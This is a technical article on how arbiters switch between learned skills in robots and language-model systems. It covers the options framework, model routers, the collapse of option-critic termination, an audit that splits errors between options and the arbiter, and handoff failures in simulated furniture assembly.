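# Failures in the logic that switches between learned skills

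## What arbitration between skills is and how it can fail

In robotics and artificial intelligence, arbitration is the process of deciding which of several skills controls a system at a given moment. A skill is anything that can do one part of a task, such as a learned controller, a software tool, a package of written instructions, or a whole language model. The arbiter is the component that picks the skill and takes control back afterwards. In language-model systems, engineers usually call it a router or an orchestrator.

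Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has three skills: vacuuming, returning to its charger, and backing out of tight spots. The arbiter chooses between them using the battery level, the bump sensor and a map of the floor already covered. It runs the vacuuming skill until the battery is low, switches to docking, and resumes vacuuming once the battery is charged. If the wheels catch on a rug, it switches to the escape skill. Even if all three skills work perfectly, the floor can stay dirty because the arbiter switches to docking every few minutes. The floor will also stay dirty if the arbiter is faultless but the docking skill keeps missing the charging contacts, which requires a different repair.

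Roboticists first studied the problem as "action selection". In the early 1990s Rodney Brooks of MIT was building robots out of "behaviors", small programs that each connect sensing directly to action. His paper *Integrated Systems Based on Behaviors* set three requirements for any scheme that chooses among them: the robot should not flip rapidly between inconsistent behaviors, it should recharge when its batteries are low but not when they are full, and a floor-cleaning robot should get the floor clean. At the end of the decade, the mathematical treatment came from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defined a skill as an "option", and this definition is still the usual starting point. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues,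 2025), an overview of the field, adopts it with little change.

### The parts of an option

An option has three parts. The initiation set, I, contains the states in which the option may start. The policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state while the option is running. The termination function, β, gives the probability that the option stops in each state. Sutton and colleagues use the example of opening a door. The initiation set contains only states in which there is a door, the policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the termination function ends the option when the door is open. Their battery-docking option may start only where the charger is in sight, and it stops when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger.

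The arbiter picks an option whose initiation set includes the current state s. That option's policy selects an action, and the world moves to a new state s′. The option then stops with probability β(s′) or selects another action. Once it stops, the arbiter chooses again. A termination rule that depends only on the current state cannot implement a timeout, because it cannot count elapsed steps, so Sutton and colleagues also allow policies and termination rules that depend on everything that has happened since the option began.

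Behavior trees, which game developers invented to control computer characters and roboticists later adopted, have the same parts. The root of the tree periodically sends a signal, called a tick, down the branches to a leaf, which does some work and returns success, failure or running. *A Framework for Constrained and Adaptive Behavior-Based Agents* (Pereira and Engel, 2015) proves that a tree built from the standard node types is a special case of options. Its initiation sets contain every state, because nothing checks a node before it runs. A designer who wants the robot to dock only on a low battery therefore has to put a condition node in front of the docking skill. A skill terminates by returning success or failure. The arbiter is the set of inner nodes, which call their children in an order the designer has fixed. For example, a fallback node (Pereira and Engel call it a priority node)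 tries its children in turn until one returns success or running.

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill for language-model agents by an applicability condition, a policy, a termination condition and a callable interface (its name, parameters and return values). It explicitly maps the first three onto the parts of an option. Without an applicability condition, a skill cannot select itself; without a termination condition, its caller has no signal for when to resume; and without an interface, no program can call it. In *Skill-Pro* (2026), the activation condition, procedure and termination condition are all written in plain English, so whether a skill may start depends on how a language model interprets a sentence.

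The simplest case is a model router, which sends each question to one of several language models. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes most routers as a predictor, which estimates each model's chance of answering correctly, followed by a selector, which picks the model with the highest estimate. Any model can start on any question, and it stops when its answer is complete.

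| System | Skill | Where it may start | When it stops | Arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Option | Initiation set | Termination function | Policy over options |
| Behavior tree | Action node or subtree | Any state, unless a condition node guards it | On returning success or failure | Inner nodes |
| Language-model agent | Tool or instruction package | Applicability condition, often a written description | Termination condition or returned result | The model itself or an orchestrator |
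| Model router | Language model | Any question | At the end of its answer | Predictor and selector |

The boundary between arbiter and skill is less clear than it looks in the table. In the options framework, the termination condition belongs to the skill, but Jiang and colleagues point out that an orchestrator may supply both the applicability and termination conditions from outside. When a skill runs too long, the fault may therefore lie with the orchestrator in one system and with the skill in another, even if the two systems behave identically.

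### How arbitration fails

Choosing the wrong skill is the most obvious failure, as when the vacuum cleaner docks with a full battery. Researchers can measure this error in model routers by putting the same question to every model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did so with 20 small models in *LLMRouterBench* and found that when only one or a few models have the right answer, routers often miss them. On the 410 test questions that at most three of the models answered correctly, two of the leading routers were right only 24.6% and 23.2% of the time. An arbiter can also choose no skill, as when the vacuum cleaner sits idle on a dirty floor or a language model answers from memory although a suitable tool is available. This counts as a failure only if some skill would have done better.

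Other failures concern timing. The robot may leave its charger at 30%, which is stopping too early, or vacuum until it can no longer reach home, which is stopping too late. Sutton and colleagues give an exact criterion for the late case. An option has run too long if stopping it and choosing again has a higher value than continuing it. They prove that an agent that checks this at every step, and interrupts the option when it holds, does at least as well as one that always waits for the option to finish. Termination rules can also be learned from reward, as in the option-critic method. Chattering is another timing failure, in which the arbiter switches back and forth so quickly that no skill makes progress. A robot whose battery reading hovers around the docking threshold may turn toward the charger, turn back toward the dust, and turn again. Each switch looks reasonable on its own, so the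 fault is visible only in the sequence. To prevent this, Brooks gave his six-legged robot Attila some hysteresis, setting the level at which a behavior switched off below the level at which it switched on.

The remaining failures occur when one skill hands over to the next. The vacuuming skill may finish with the robot wedged between chair legs, where the docking skill has never learned to start. This is a handoff in a bad state. In theory, the initiation set prevents it. When Sutton and colleagues chain two options, they omit the second if the first ends outside the second's initiation set. But Klissarov and colleagues note that researchers commonly assume an option can start anywhere, so this protection is often absent.

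The arbiter may also act on a false report from a skill. Suppose the docking skill returns success as soon as the robot touches the charger, even though the charging contacts have not met. The arbiter then keeps waiting for the battery to charge. If a skill falsely reports failure, the arbiter starts a second skill to redo finished work.

### Dividing the blame by substitution

For any of these failures, we can get a first answer to whether the arbiter or the skills were at fault by imagining each of the other available skills running in the same situation. If one of them would have done better, the failure is an arbitration error. If the failure would remain even with the best available skill, it is a skill error.

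With probabilities the two can be present at once, in measurable amounts. Let q_o(s) be the chance of finishing the task when skill o runs from state s, and let c be the skill the arbiter chose. Then

1 − q_c(s) = [1 − max q_o(s)] + [max q_o(s) − q_c(s)]

where the maximum is over all available skills. The left side is the chance of failure. The first bracket is the skills' shortfall, the failure that would remain under the best choice. The second is the arbiter's shortfall, the chance of success it gave away by choosing something else. The equation is trivially true, since the maximum cancels.

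If an arbiter picks the second of three skills whose chances of success are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the chance of failure is 0.4. Of this, 0.1 is the skills' shortfall and 0.3 is the arbiter's. In a hundred such situations, about forty runs would fail, and a perfect arbiter would cut that to about ten. The formula divides the failure rate between the skills and the arbiter, but it does not identify which thirty failures were the arbiter's. A single failed run may have been bad luck after a good choice.

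The same formula can cover two of the failures above. "No skill" and "continue with the current skill" can each count as a choice with its own chance of success, and including the second means the same test also applies to late stopping.

The first bracket also covers missing skills. If every available skill is poor, the arbiter's shortfall is small whatever it picks. In a similar finding, *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) reports that when a commercial model router does worse than random routing, the more likely cause is the set of models it can choose from. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, use a yes-or-no version of the test. They sort states into three groups: those where no option was usable, those where the arbiter missed a usable option, and those where it chose one.

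Lu and colleagues' data make it possible to divide the failures of real systems between the models and the router. They compared 21 routing methods, and on one test set with nine models to choose from, the best routers reached about 68.4% accuracy. An "oracle" that picks a correct model whenever one exists would have reached 82.7%. So of the roughly 32 percentage points of failure, about 17 came from questions no model answered correctly, and about 14 from the router choosing a wrong model when a correct one was available. Lucky one-off answers might have raised the oracle's score, so Lu and colleagues also sampled ten answers per question and took the majority verdict. The oracle's score fell only to 81.7%.

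The 14 points probably still overstate the router's shortfall, because an oracle of this kind picks a skill after the results are known. Suppose the three skills in the worked example succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.972, which is what a hindsight oracle would score. Measured against that score, the arbiter's shortfall would be 0.372 instead of 0.3, although no arbiter that has to choose beforehand can do better than 0.9.

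Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, therefore separate three quantities: the best choice in hindsight, the best choice possible from the information available before any model answers, and what a trained router achieves on new questions. They tested eight small models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Choosing the best model for each question in hindsight would have scored 91.3%. The best single model scored 60.7%, and the best router beat it by only 2.3 points. Across four such tests, the best routers recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of the gap between the best single model and the best choice in hindsight. It is unknown how much more a better router could recover, because one router's failure to find a signal in the question does not prove there is none. Lu and colleagues offer some evidence that the signal is weak. A tenfold increase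 in training data, together with larger text encoders and further training, improved eight routers by only 1.24 points on average.

It therefore seems fairest to let s stand for what the arbiter could observe when it chose. This definition also affects whether a false report counts as a failure of the skill or of the arbiter. If the docking skill's reports are usually right, waiting for a charge is the best response to "success", and the occasional dead battery counts toward the skills' shortfall. The same wait would look like an arbitration error if we judged it against the true position of the contacts, which the arbiter could not sense.

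### Later choices

There is a catch in q_o(s) itself. The chance of finishing the task from s depends on skill o and also on every skill that runs after it. Sutton and colleagues build this into their definition: the value of an option is what the agent can expect if it follows the option to its end and then goes on choosing by a stated rule. In the equations of Klissarov and colleagues, the value of running an option on arrival in a new state s′ is

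(1 − β) × (value of continuing the option) + β × (value of letting the arbiter choose again)

with β the chance of stopping in s′. The last term averages over whatever the arbiter tends to pick next, so its later mistakes lower the score of the skill that runs now.

This can change whether the arbiter or the skills are blamed for failure. Suppose the first skill's value of 0.9 assumed sensible choices afterwards, but the actual arbiter usually makes a bad choice after that skill, so its real chance of success is 0.5. The other two values stay the same. The second skill, at 0.6, is now the best option, and the arbiter did choose it. The arbiter's shortfall therefore drops to zero. The skills' shortfall rises to 0.4, even though no skill has changed, because it now includes the effect of the arbiter's later errors.

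The split therefore holds only once we assume how the later choices are made, and we can do this in more than one way. An engineer can assume that the arbiter keeps choosing as it actually does. This shows whether a different choice at this point would have helped the current system, which is useful for a local repair but hides later errors in the way just shown. The alternative is to assume the best possible choices from then on. The loss from each decision is then counted separately, and over a whole run these losses add up, on average, to the full gap in performance between the actual arbiter and a perfect one. However, this requires knowing the best later choices. A computer can work them out exactly in a small simulated world, but nobody can do so for a robot in a house. Benchmarks for identifying which step caused a team of language-model agents to fail face the same difficulty. A router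 that sends one question to one model has no later choices to make assumptions about, which is largely why the cleanest measurements of arbitration error come from routers.

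## Option-critic: learning when a skill should stop

Option-critic, the method set out in *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016), learns from reward when a skill should stop. A designer can also write such a rule by hand, such as the one that tells a robot vacuum cleaner when to end docking. Option-critic learns the options, their termination functions and the arbiter together, and the designer supplies only the number of options. The termination functions tend to fail in a characteristic way, which Liu and Jing explained in September 2026. They also traced the agent's remaining mistakes, state by state, to the options or to the arbiter.

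### How option-critic learns

The method keeps a running estimate, called the critic, of the reward the agent can expect. Q(s, o) is the estimated value of running option o from state s, and V(s) is the value of letting the arbiter choose an option in s. After each action, the program corrects the critic using the reward received. It then makes the action more likely if it did better than the option's average, and adjusts the termination function at the new state s′. If the option then stops, the arbiter usually picks the option with the highest Q, but occasionally picks one at random to keep learning about the others. Any option may start in any state, because Bacon and colleagues left out initiation sets.

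"The Option-Critic Architecture" tests the method in FourRooms, a small grid maze whose four rooms connect through doorways. The researchers moved the goal after each agent had made 1,000 attempts to reach it. Averaged over 350 runs, the option-critic agent recovered faster than two agents without options. Its options tended to stop near the doorways, although nobody had programmed them to. In three of four Atari video games, an agent with eight options outscored an earlier system without options.

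Two kinds of collapse soon became familiar, and either one leaves the agent no better off than it would be without options. Klissarov and colleagues report in their overview that options often shrink until each lasts a single step, and that sometimes one option ends up running throughout every episode.

### Why options shrink to one step

The first collapse follows from the update itself. In this notation, the value of option o on arrival in s′ is

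(1 − β) × Q(s′, o) + β × V(s′) = Q(s′, o) − β × A(s′, o)

where A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′) is the option's advantage, meaning how much better it is to continue than to let the arbiter choose. If the advantage is negative, a higher β gives a higher value, so learning raises β. If it is positive, learning lowers β.

Now suppose the arbiter always picks the option with the highest value. Then V(s′) is the maximum of Q(s′, o′) over all options o′, and the advantage becomes

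A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − max Q(s′, o′)

No option can be worth more than the best one, so the advantage is never positive. With three options worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the advantages are 0, −0.3 and −0.6. The stopping probability rises for the second and third options and doesn't change for the first. Early in training the estimates are noisy, so the best option will sometimes look second best. Each time, its stopping probability goes up, and no later update brings it down.

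This derivation needs a qualification, because Bacon and colleagues define V as the average value of the options the arbiter picks, including its random choices. If the arbiter picks at random a tenth of the time, V in the example is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.87, and the best option has an advantage of +0.03. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), which applies option-critic to neural networks that switch between internal "experts", says the update makes an option run longer if it beats the average choice. But this effect is weak, and it disappears as the arbiter stops exploring. In *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017), Harb, Bacon and colleagues trained Atari agents whose arbiters picked at random 10% of the time, and the stopping probability still rose quickly to 100%.

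The collapse does not reduce the agent's reward, at least in theory. As Bacon and colleagues point out, single actions are enough to solve any task of this kind, and an arbiter that chooses again at every step can always choose the same option again. The reward does not include the reasons for wanting longer options, such as using less computation to choose and reusing skills in new tasks.

### What the learned rule contributes

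Learning the stopping probability may achieve nothing if it drifts toward 1. Liu and Jing analyze the rule that the update approaches, which continues an option only if it is worth strictly more than V. If the arbiter picks the option with the highest estimated value and the rule uses the same estimates, V equals that highest value. The running option can never be worth more, so the rule stops it at every step, and the agent behaves exactly like one built to stop every time.

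The arbiter and the termination test may also use different value estimates. To explore, the arbiter often adds a bonus to the value of options the agent has rarely tried and picks the option with the highest total. If the termination test leaves out the bonus, it can keep an option running when the arbiter would have switched to a rarely tried one.

Liu and Jing construct an example with two options. One always pays 0.5. The other pays 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better by 0.25 on average. The agent tries the better option twice at the start, and with probability 1/16 it gets 0 both times. Its estimate for that option is then 0, below 0.5, so the test keeps the worse option running and the agent never tries the better one again. The expected loss after T steps is therefore at least 1/16 × 0.25 × (T − 2), or (T − 2)/64. An agent that stops every time loses at most about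 64 ln T + 2. After a million steps, these bounds are about 15,625 and 886.

The guarantee that Sutton and colleagues proved for interrupting options does not prevent this, because it assumes exact values and a fixed arbiter. However, the example is a worst case. Liu and Jing also give an example in which the learned rule does better, because the running option is already the best and exploring would only reduce reward. Their proof concerns an arbiter that explores using bonuses, whereas option-critic's arbiter explores by picking options at random. The proof rules out a general guarantee for learned stopping, but it does not show how often the problem arises in option-critic.

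They therefore measured the effect in FourRooms, on a grid with 103 cells besides the goal. They trained 350 agents per condition, each with a different random seed, and compared agents that shared a seed across conditions. After 1,000 episodes they switched off both learning and random actions inside the options. They then calculated the exact average number of steps to the goal from all 103 cells, cutting off each attempt at 1,000 steps.

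In a version of the task that penalizes the agent for every step, this average fell from 962.5 with one option to 821.4 with two, 377.2 with four and 117.4 with eight. When Liu and Jing forced every option to stop after one step, the averages were 963.2, 822.3, 384.4 and 122.5. The differences are within statistical error for every number of options, so the benefit of extra options here does not depend on their lasting longer than one step.

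Results during training are less uniform. In the original version of the task, where only reaching the goal earns reward, learned stopping shortened episodes by 12% to 24% with two options, made little difference with four, and lengthened them by 11% to 37% with eight. This fits the theory, since an arbiter with more options has more to explore. But a version with neural networks and continuous movement showed no consistent pattern. With eight options, learned stopping reduced the number of steps by 29.0% in one environment and increased it by 16.4% in another, and both confidence intervals include zero.

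There is also weak evidence that learned stopping speeds up training. Johnson and Weitzenfeld (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, trained a simulated robot in a four-room maze. It needed about 118,490 steps to settle on a path with learned stopping and 172,864 with forced stopping, although the final paths were about equally long. A frozen evaluation after a fixed amount of training could miss such a difference. The evidence is weak because the standard method's average ranged from 112,610 to 175,056 steps across their four experiments in this maze, apparently with the same settings, and the forced-stopping result lies within that range.

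### Auditing the options and the arbiter separately

Liu and Jing examined every option in every cell to find out what extra options contribute. They counted a move as correct if it brings the agent closer to the goal, which they could check because FourRooms is small enough to compute the shortest path from each cell. Two moves are correct in 65 of the 103 cells, and one is correct in the other 38. Liu and Jing call an option "necrotic" in a cell if its preferred move there is incorrect.

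They could then use the yes-or-no substitution test to sort each trained agent's cells into three groups: skill errors, where every option is wrong; arbitration errors, where the agent missed a usable option; and correct choices. The test assumes the best possible later choices, since a move counts as correct only if it begins a shortest path.

The table gives the results for a version of the grid in which random jumps sometimes disrupt the agent's movement.

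| Number of options | Every option wrong | Usable option missed | Correct choice | Average steps to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% | 959.5 |
| 2 | 36.5% | 17.6% | 45.9% | 875.8 |
| 4 | 15.5% | 32.9% | 51.6% | 509.4 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 42.7% | 53.4% | 220.5 |

With one option, all the errors are skill errors, because the arbiter has nothing to choose between. With eight options, the arbiter accounts for 42.7 of the 46.6 percentage points of error. But the options themselves did not improve, since the average option was wrong in 59.0% of cells when it was the only one and in 59.4% when it was one of eight.

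These figures are almost exactly what guessing would produce. Suppose each option picked one direction per cell at random and kept it. It would be wrong half the time in the 65 cells with two correct moves, and three-quarters of the time in the 38 cells with one. The share of cells in which all K options are wrong would be

(65 × 0.5^K + 38 × 0.75^K) / 103

which comes to 59.2%, 36.5%, 15.6% and 3.9% for one, two, four and eight options. The measured shares differ from these by at most 0.2 points. Extra options seem to help because each adds another guess. Liu and Jing conclude that the options fail together somewhat more often than independent ones would, because independence predicts 1.5% for eight options. But that prediction treats all cells alike, and the formula suggests that the cells with only one correct move account for the whole difference.

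By the same arithmetic, picking among the eight options at random would be right in about 41% of cells, and a perfect arbiter would be right in 96.1%. The trained arbiter was right in 53.4%, so it had learned something, but it achieved less than a quarter of the possible improvement over random choice.

The number of steps falls more sharply than the 12-point rise in correct choices would suggest, probably because the frozen arbiter still picks at random a tenth of the time. A random pick will eventually find a usable option if one exists, but if every option is wrong, the agent can stay stuck until the attempt ends. Failing to choose a usable option therefore delays the agent less, on average, than having none. The percentages in the table do not measure this difference, and they count every cell equally, however often the agent visits it.

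The audit's greatest limitation is that it requires knowing the correct actions, which are available in a small maze but not in most real tasks. Liu and Jing suggest using a strong reference agent or a learned critic instead, but any error in the substitute would carry over into the division of blame.

### Why one option can be enough

The options keep their initial action choices because of how they convert scores into actions. Each option uses a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, with a "temperature" that controls how strongly it favors the highest score. The original settings use a temperature of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.25, which together multiply the effect of each experience by 0.25/0.001 = 250.

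Suppose an option starts with four equally likely moves, and one of them turns out 0.032 better than expected, on a scale where reaching the goal earns 1. That move's lead in the softmax becomes 250 × 0.032 = 8, and its probability jumps from 25% to e⁸/(e⁸ + 3), or 99.9%. The option then almost never takes the other three. Updates to the favored move also shrink toward zero, because their size depends on how uncertain the choice still is. The option's behavior is now fixed by an estimate from a critic that has barely begun to learn, and more training does not change it. Liu and Jing call this policy necrosis.

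To test the explanation, they trained agents for 500 episodes in the original version of the task, copied them, and continued the training in two branches. They replaced a tenth of the actions with random ones in only one branch. Agents in both branches used the same learning rule and took no random actions inside their options during the final evaluation.

With a single option, exploration cut the average from 306.7 steps to 55.4, and all 350 agents improved. Much of the gain came within ten episodes of the split, when the average fell from 318.7 to 156.1. Agents with eight options and no exploration needed 56.4 steps, about the same as agents with one option and exploration. Adding exploration to the eight-option agents made them slightly worse, at 60.4 steps.

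The pattern is stronger in the version that penalizes each step, where an agent with one option needed 963.2 steps without exploration and 36.5 with it. With exploration on, agents with more options did worse, and those with eight needed 85.0 steps. More options have to share the same amount of training, and the arbiter has more of them to tell apart.

Unlike the results on stopping, these results carried over to neural networks. In two continuous environments, single-option agents without added exploration averaged 977 and 970 steps, close to the 1,000-step limit. Two ways of adding exploration reduced the averages to between 156 and 299 steps. The failure occurred even in the environment with a temperature of 0.5, so it does not require the extreme setting of the original.

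The audit identifies which component could have prevented an error if the others stayed the same, but not which change in training would help most. The eight-option results point to the arbiter, and a better arbiter would help that agent, but improving the options helped more. In the version that penalizes each step, a single option trained with exploration needed 36.5 steps, while eight options trained without it needed more than 117.

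The two kinds of error can also cause each other. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) describes a simulated walking task in which one option came to dominate. When noisy estimates led the arbiter to select the neglected option, the walker's performance dropped. Selecting it was an arbitration error, but the option was probably weak because the arbiter had rarely run it.

### Earlier remedies

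Long before this audit, researchers had tried to keep options from shrinking. Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to the advantage in the termination update. This raises the best option's advantage from 0 to 0.01, which is enough to lower its stopping probability. Harb and colleagues justified this margin on the grounds that choosing an option takes computation. They penalize the agent with a "deliberation cost" each time an option stops, so an option tends to continue unless choosing again is better by more than the penalty. In the maze-like Atari game Amidar, options trained this way continued along the corridors and stopped at certain intersections, where the agent had a decision to make.

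The drawback is that someone has to set the deliberation cost. In the game Asterix, Harb and colleagues' agent scored 1,950 without a cost, 8,700 with the best one they tried and 700 with another. Klissarov, Bacon and colleagues (2017) had the same difficulty with simulated walking robots in *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks*, because the right cost depends on the size of the rewards. Even with a cost, one option in their standard tasks ran only at the start of each episode.

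Johnson and Weitzenfeld produced both collapses by changing only the margin. With no margin, options lasted 1.03 steps on average, and the shortest path the robot found took about 31 steps. With a margin of 0.08, options lasted 45 steps and the shortest path took 50, so a single option covered most of the route. The second collapse was more damaging here because the path was longer.

Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, replace the fixed cost with one that varies by state. It equals the running option's lead over the best alternative, or zero if the option has no lead. They cannot train this cost on reward, because the agent would always gain by lowering it to zero, so they fit it to the lead separately. In FourRooms, plain option-critic's options lasted 1.46 steps, and the agent took 26.6 steps to reach the goal. A cost based on how long options had already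 lasted stretched them to 27.3 steps but lengthened the paths to 68.7. With the new cost, options lasted 3.0 steps and paths took 19.1. In a ball-rolling maze, agents with the new cost succeeded in 52% of their first ten attempts after the goal moved, against 18% with a fixed cost. But Ammoura and colleagues did not test an agent that stops at every step, or one with added exploration inside its options, so it is unclear whether better stopping caused the improvement.

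The arbiter can also decide in advance how long an option will run. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025), it picks an option and a length together. Running an option once for eight steps has the same effect as running it twice for four steps each, so reward alone doesn't favor either choice. The training objective includes a bonus for variety, which keeps the arbiter from settling on the shortest lengths.

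Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *The Termination Critic*, removed reward from the stopping rule. They train each option to end in a small, predictable set of states, while its policy still learns from reward. In FourRooms, with a goal that moved every 20 episodes, their options stopped in tight clusters of cells, while options trained with a deliberation cost tended to stop either everywhere or nowhere. Their agent also learned faster than one with a deliberation cost. The method assumes that every option eventually stops, but they had no general way to ensure this.

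Liu and Jing call both the deliberation cost and the termination critic stopgaps, arguing that they keep the stopping probability away from 1 without removing the reason it rises. This is a fair description of the deliberation cost, which uses a hand-tuned constant to offset the reward's incentive to stop. It fits the termination critic less well, because a stopping rule that ignores reward is not subject to that incentive. Liu and Jing's proofs cover only stopping rules trained on return, and they leave the question of whether either remedy helps to future work.

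Neither remedy is aimed at missed options, the main error left in the eight-option audit. Interest functions come closer to addressing them. *Options of Interest* (Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues, 2020) gives each option a learned score for every state and multiplies the arbiter's probability of choosing the option by that score. The score works as a soft initiation set, making an option unlikely to start where it is of little use. In FourRooms, agents with interest functions reached the goal in roughly 100 fewer steps than plain option-critic agents, averaged over 70 runs. Their options specialized in different rooms, while the plain agents' options stopped everywhere. The options and scores were learned together, so the gain may have come from better options as well as better choices between them.

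## Furniture assembly: skills that fail at the handoff

Option-critic lets an agent start any option in any state, but a robot's learned skill for handling objects usually works only from states similar to those in its training. A skill that works when engineers test it separately can therefore fail when the previous skill ends in an unfamiliar state. A 2021 study of simulated furniture assembly shows how this happens, and researchers have since tried several repairs. Each repair changes a different component, so it is hard to say which one was at fault.

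### Skill chaining

*Skill Discovery in Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains using Skill Chaining* (Konidaris and Barto, 2009) proposed building skills backwards from the goal, so that each ends where the next can begin. The agent first learns a skill that reaches the goal from nearby. It runs this skill many times and trains a classifier to predict which states the skill will succeed from. These states, the skill's initiation set, become the target of a second skill, which stops as soon as the agent enters one of them. The second skill's initiation set becomes the target of a third, and so on until the chain reaches the agent's starting point.

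The method was tested in Pinball, a simulated game in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles into a hole. Within 50 attempts, agents that built chains did better than agents without options, averaged over 100 runs. Agents given a finished set of options did well from the start, so the improvement came from the options themselves, not from the process of learning them.

In this scheme, when a skill reaches its target, the next one can start, unless the classifier is wrong. The arbiter can still leave the chain, and in one part of the course the agent learned to skip an option and steer the ball directly. The scheme works only if the agent learns the last skill first and trains each new skill to reach a state where the following one can start, but engineers often train skills separately and connect them later.

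### Assembling a table and a chair

*Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2021) trains a simulated robot arm to assemble an IKEA table and an IKEA chair. For the table, the arm attaches four legs to the top. For the chair, it attaches two supports and the front legs to the seat, then the seat to the back. Each task has four subtasks, with one skill for each. The arm returns to its starting pose after every subtask, so the handoffs differ mainly in where the furniture parts lie.

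The researchers first trained each skill separately, with the parts starting within 2 cm and 3 degrees of their standard positions. Each skill earned reward for progress on its subtask and for imitating 200 demonstrations by a scripted controller. But while attaching one leg, the robot may push another across the workspace, and the skill that has to pick up that leg has never practiced with it there.

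One remedy is to train each skill on the states that the previous one leaves behind. Clegg and colleagues did this in 2018 for simulated characters that dress themselves, and Lee and colleagues use the method, called "policy sequencing", as their main baseline. However, a skill that can start from more states also tends to end in more states, so the next skill has to handle an even wider range. This problem grows with every skill in the sequence.

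Lee and colleagues' method, T-STAR, keeps this training but also rewards each skill for ending in a state like those from which the next skill has succeeded. The program runs each skill in turn, starting either from a standard state or from one in which the previous skill ended. When the skill succeeds, the program stores its first and last states. A separate network, the discriminator, then learns to output 1 for a skill's successful starting states and 0 for the previous skill's final states.

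The discriminator for the next skill supplies an extra reward to the current one. When skill i arrives in state s′, its reward is

λ₁ × (subtask reward) + λ₂ × (imitation reward) + λ₃ × D(s′)

where D is the discriminator for skill i + 1 and the three λ's are weights. The last term counts only if the skill has completed its subtask. Suppose D gives 0.8 to a workspace with the remaining legs in order and 0.1 to one with a leg out of reach. With λ₃ = 1, the tidy ending earns 0.7 more, although the robot has attached the leg in both cases. The skills and discriminators train together, so each skill learns to handle the states it receives while the previous skill learns to leave easier ones.

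A single policy trained on the whole task with subtask and imitation rewards completed an average of 21% of the table and 22% of the chair. Policy sequencing completed 63% and 77%, and T-STAR, with the same amount of training as policy sequencing, completed 90% and 89%. Policy sequencing finished the whole table in 59% of runs and the whole chair in 0%, while T-STAR finished them in 87% and 56%.

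Policy sequencing learned the first three chair subtasks but failed at the last, where the range of starting states had grown too wide. To check this explanation, Lee and colleagues collected 300 end states of the third chair skill at each of four points in training. As training went on, the end states spread out under policy sequencing but drew closer together under T-STAR.

The last handoff probably remained the weak point even with T-STAR. If 56% of runs finish the chair and all the others lack only the last part, average progress is 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.75 = 0.89, which matches the reported figure. This inference is tentative because the figures for policy sequencing are not quite consistent. They show no finished chairs but average progress above 75%, the most a robot can reach without finishing.

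### How the losses compound

Suppose a robot has four skills that each succeed 95% of the time from the starting states used in training. If the handoffs caused no extra failures, the robot should finish 0.95⁴, or 81%, of its runs. But if the last three skills succeed only 70% of the time from the states left by the preceding skill, it finishes 0.95 × 0.70³, or 33%. Testing each skill separately from its training states would not reveal this drop, because each would still succeed 95% of the time.

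Tamura, Dong and colleagues (2026) measure this loss in *SkillWeave* with composition efficiency, the actual success rate divided by the product of the skills' separate success rates. In the example, it is 0.33/0.81, or about 40%. They tested a real robot hand on three tasks: rotating a cube, removing a nut and preparing a kettle. Multiplying the separate success rates gave an expected average of 30% of runs completed. With plain chaining, the hand completed 5%, for an average efficiency of 14%.

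They then changed how each skill ends. Near the end of a skill, the robot samples several possible movements from that skill and carries out the one that should finish closest to the starting states in the next skill's demonstrations. Without retraining, average success rose from 3 in 60 runs to 16 in 60 (27%), and efficiency rose to 87%. These samples are small.

The substitution test can't separate handoff failures from other skill failures here. If the arbiter must run four skills in a fixed order, it never has an alternative, so its shortfall is zero. All 67 points of failure in the worked example then count toward the skills' shortfall, although 48 of them would disappear if each skill started from a familiar state. To divide those 48 points further, we have to ask what could have been different at the handoff.

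### Four repairs

| Repair | What changes | Implied fault |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the next skill's starts | The skill that begins | It works from too few states |
| Narrow the previous skill's endings | The skill that ended | It does its job but leaves a poor state behind |
| Add a bridging skill | The set of available skills | A necessary skill is missing |
| Choose each end state by its value for all later skills | The arbiter | It aimed for the wrong end state |

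Researchers still use the first repair. In *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026), the program runs a trained skill repeatedly, saves the simulator's full state after each success, and trains the next skill starting from randomly chosen saved states. This makes sense when the previous skill will inevitably end in varied states, but the furniture results suggest that the method gets harder to use as chains grow longer.

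T-STAR combines this repair with the second, which narrows the range of states in which the previous skill ends. The steering method of Tamura and colleagues also narrows that range, but it is hard to place in the table. It leaves the ending skill unchanged and uses a separate rule to select among the movements that skill generates. An engineer could describe that rule as part of the skill or as part of the arbiter.

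The third repair changes neither skill. In *AtomBridge*, Pang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply it to vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They tested two such models on six simulated laboratory sequences of five or eight steps. With plain chaining, the first skill succeeded in at least 16 of 20 runs, the second succeeded in none, and the robot never finished a sequence.

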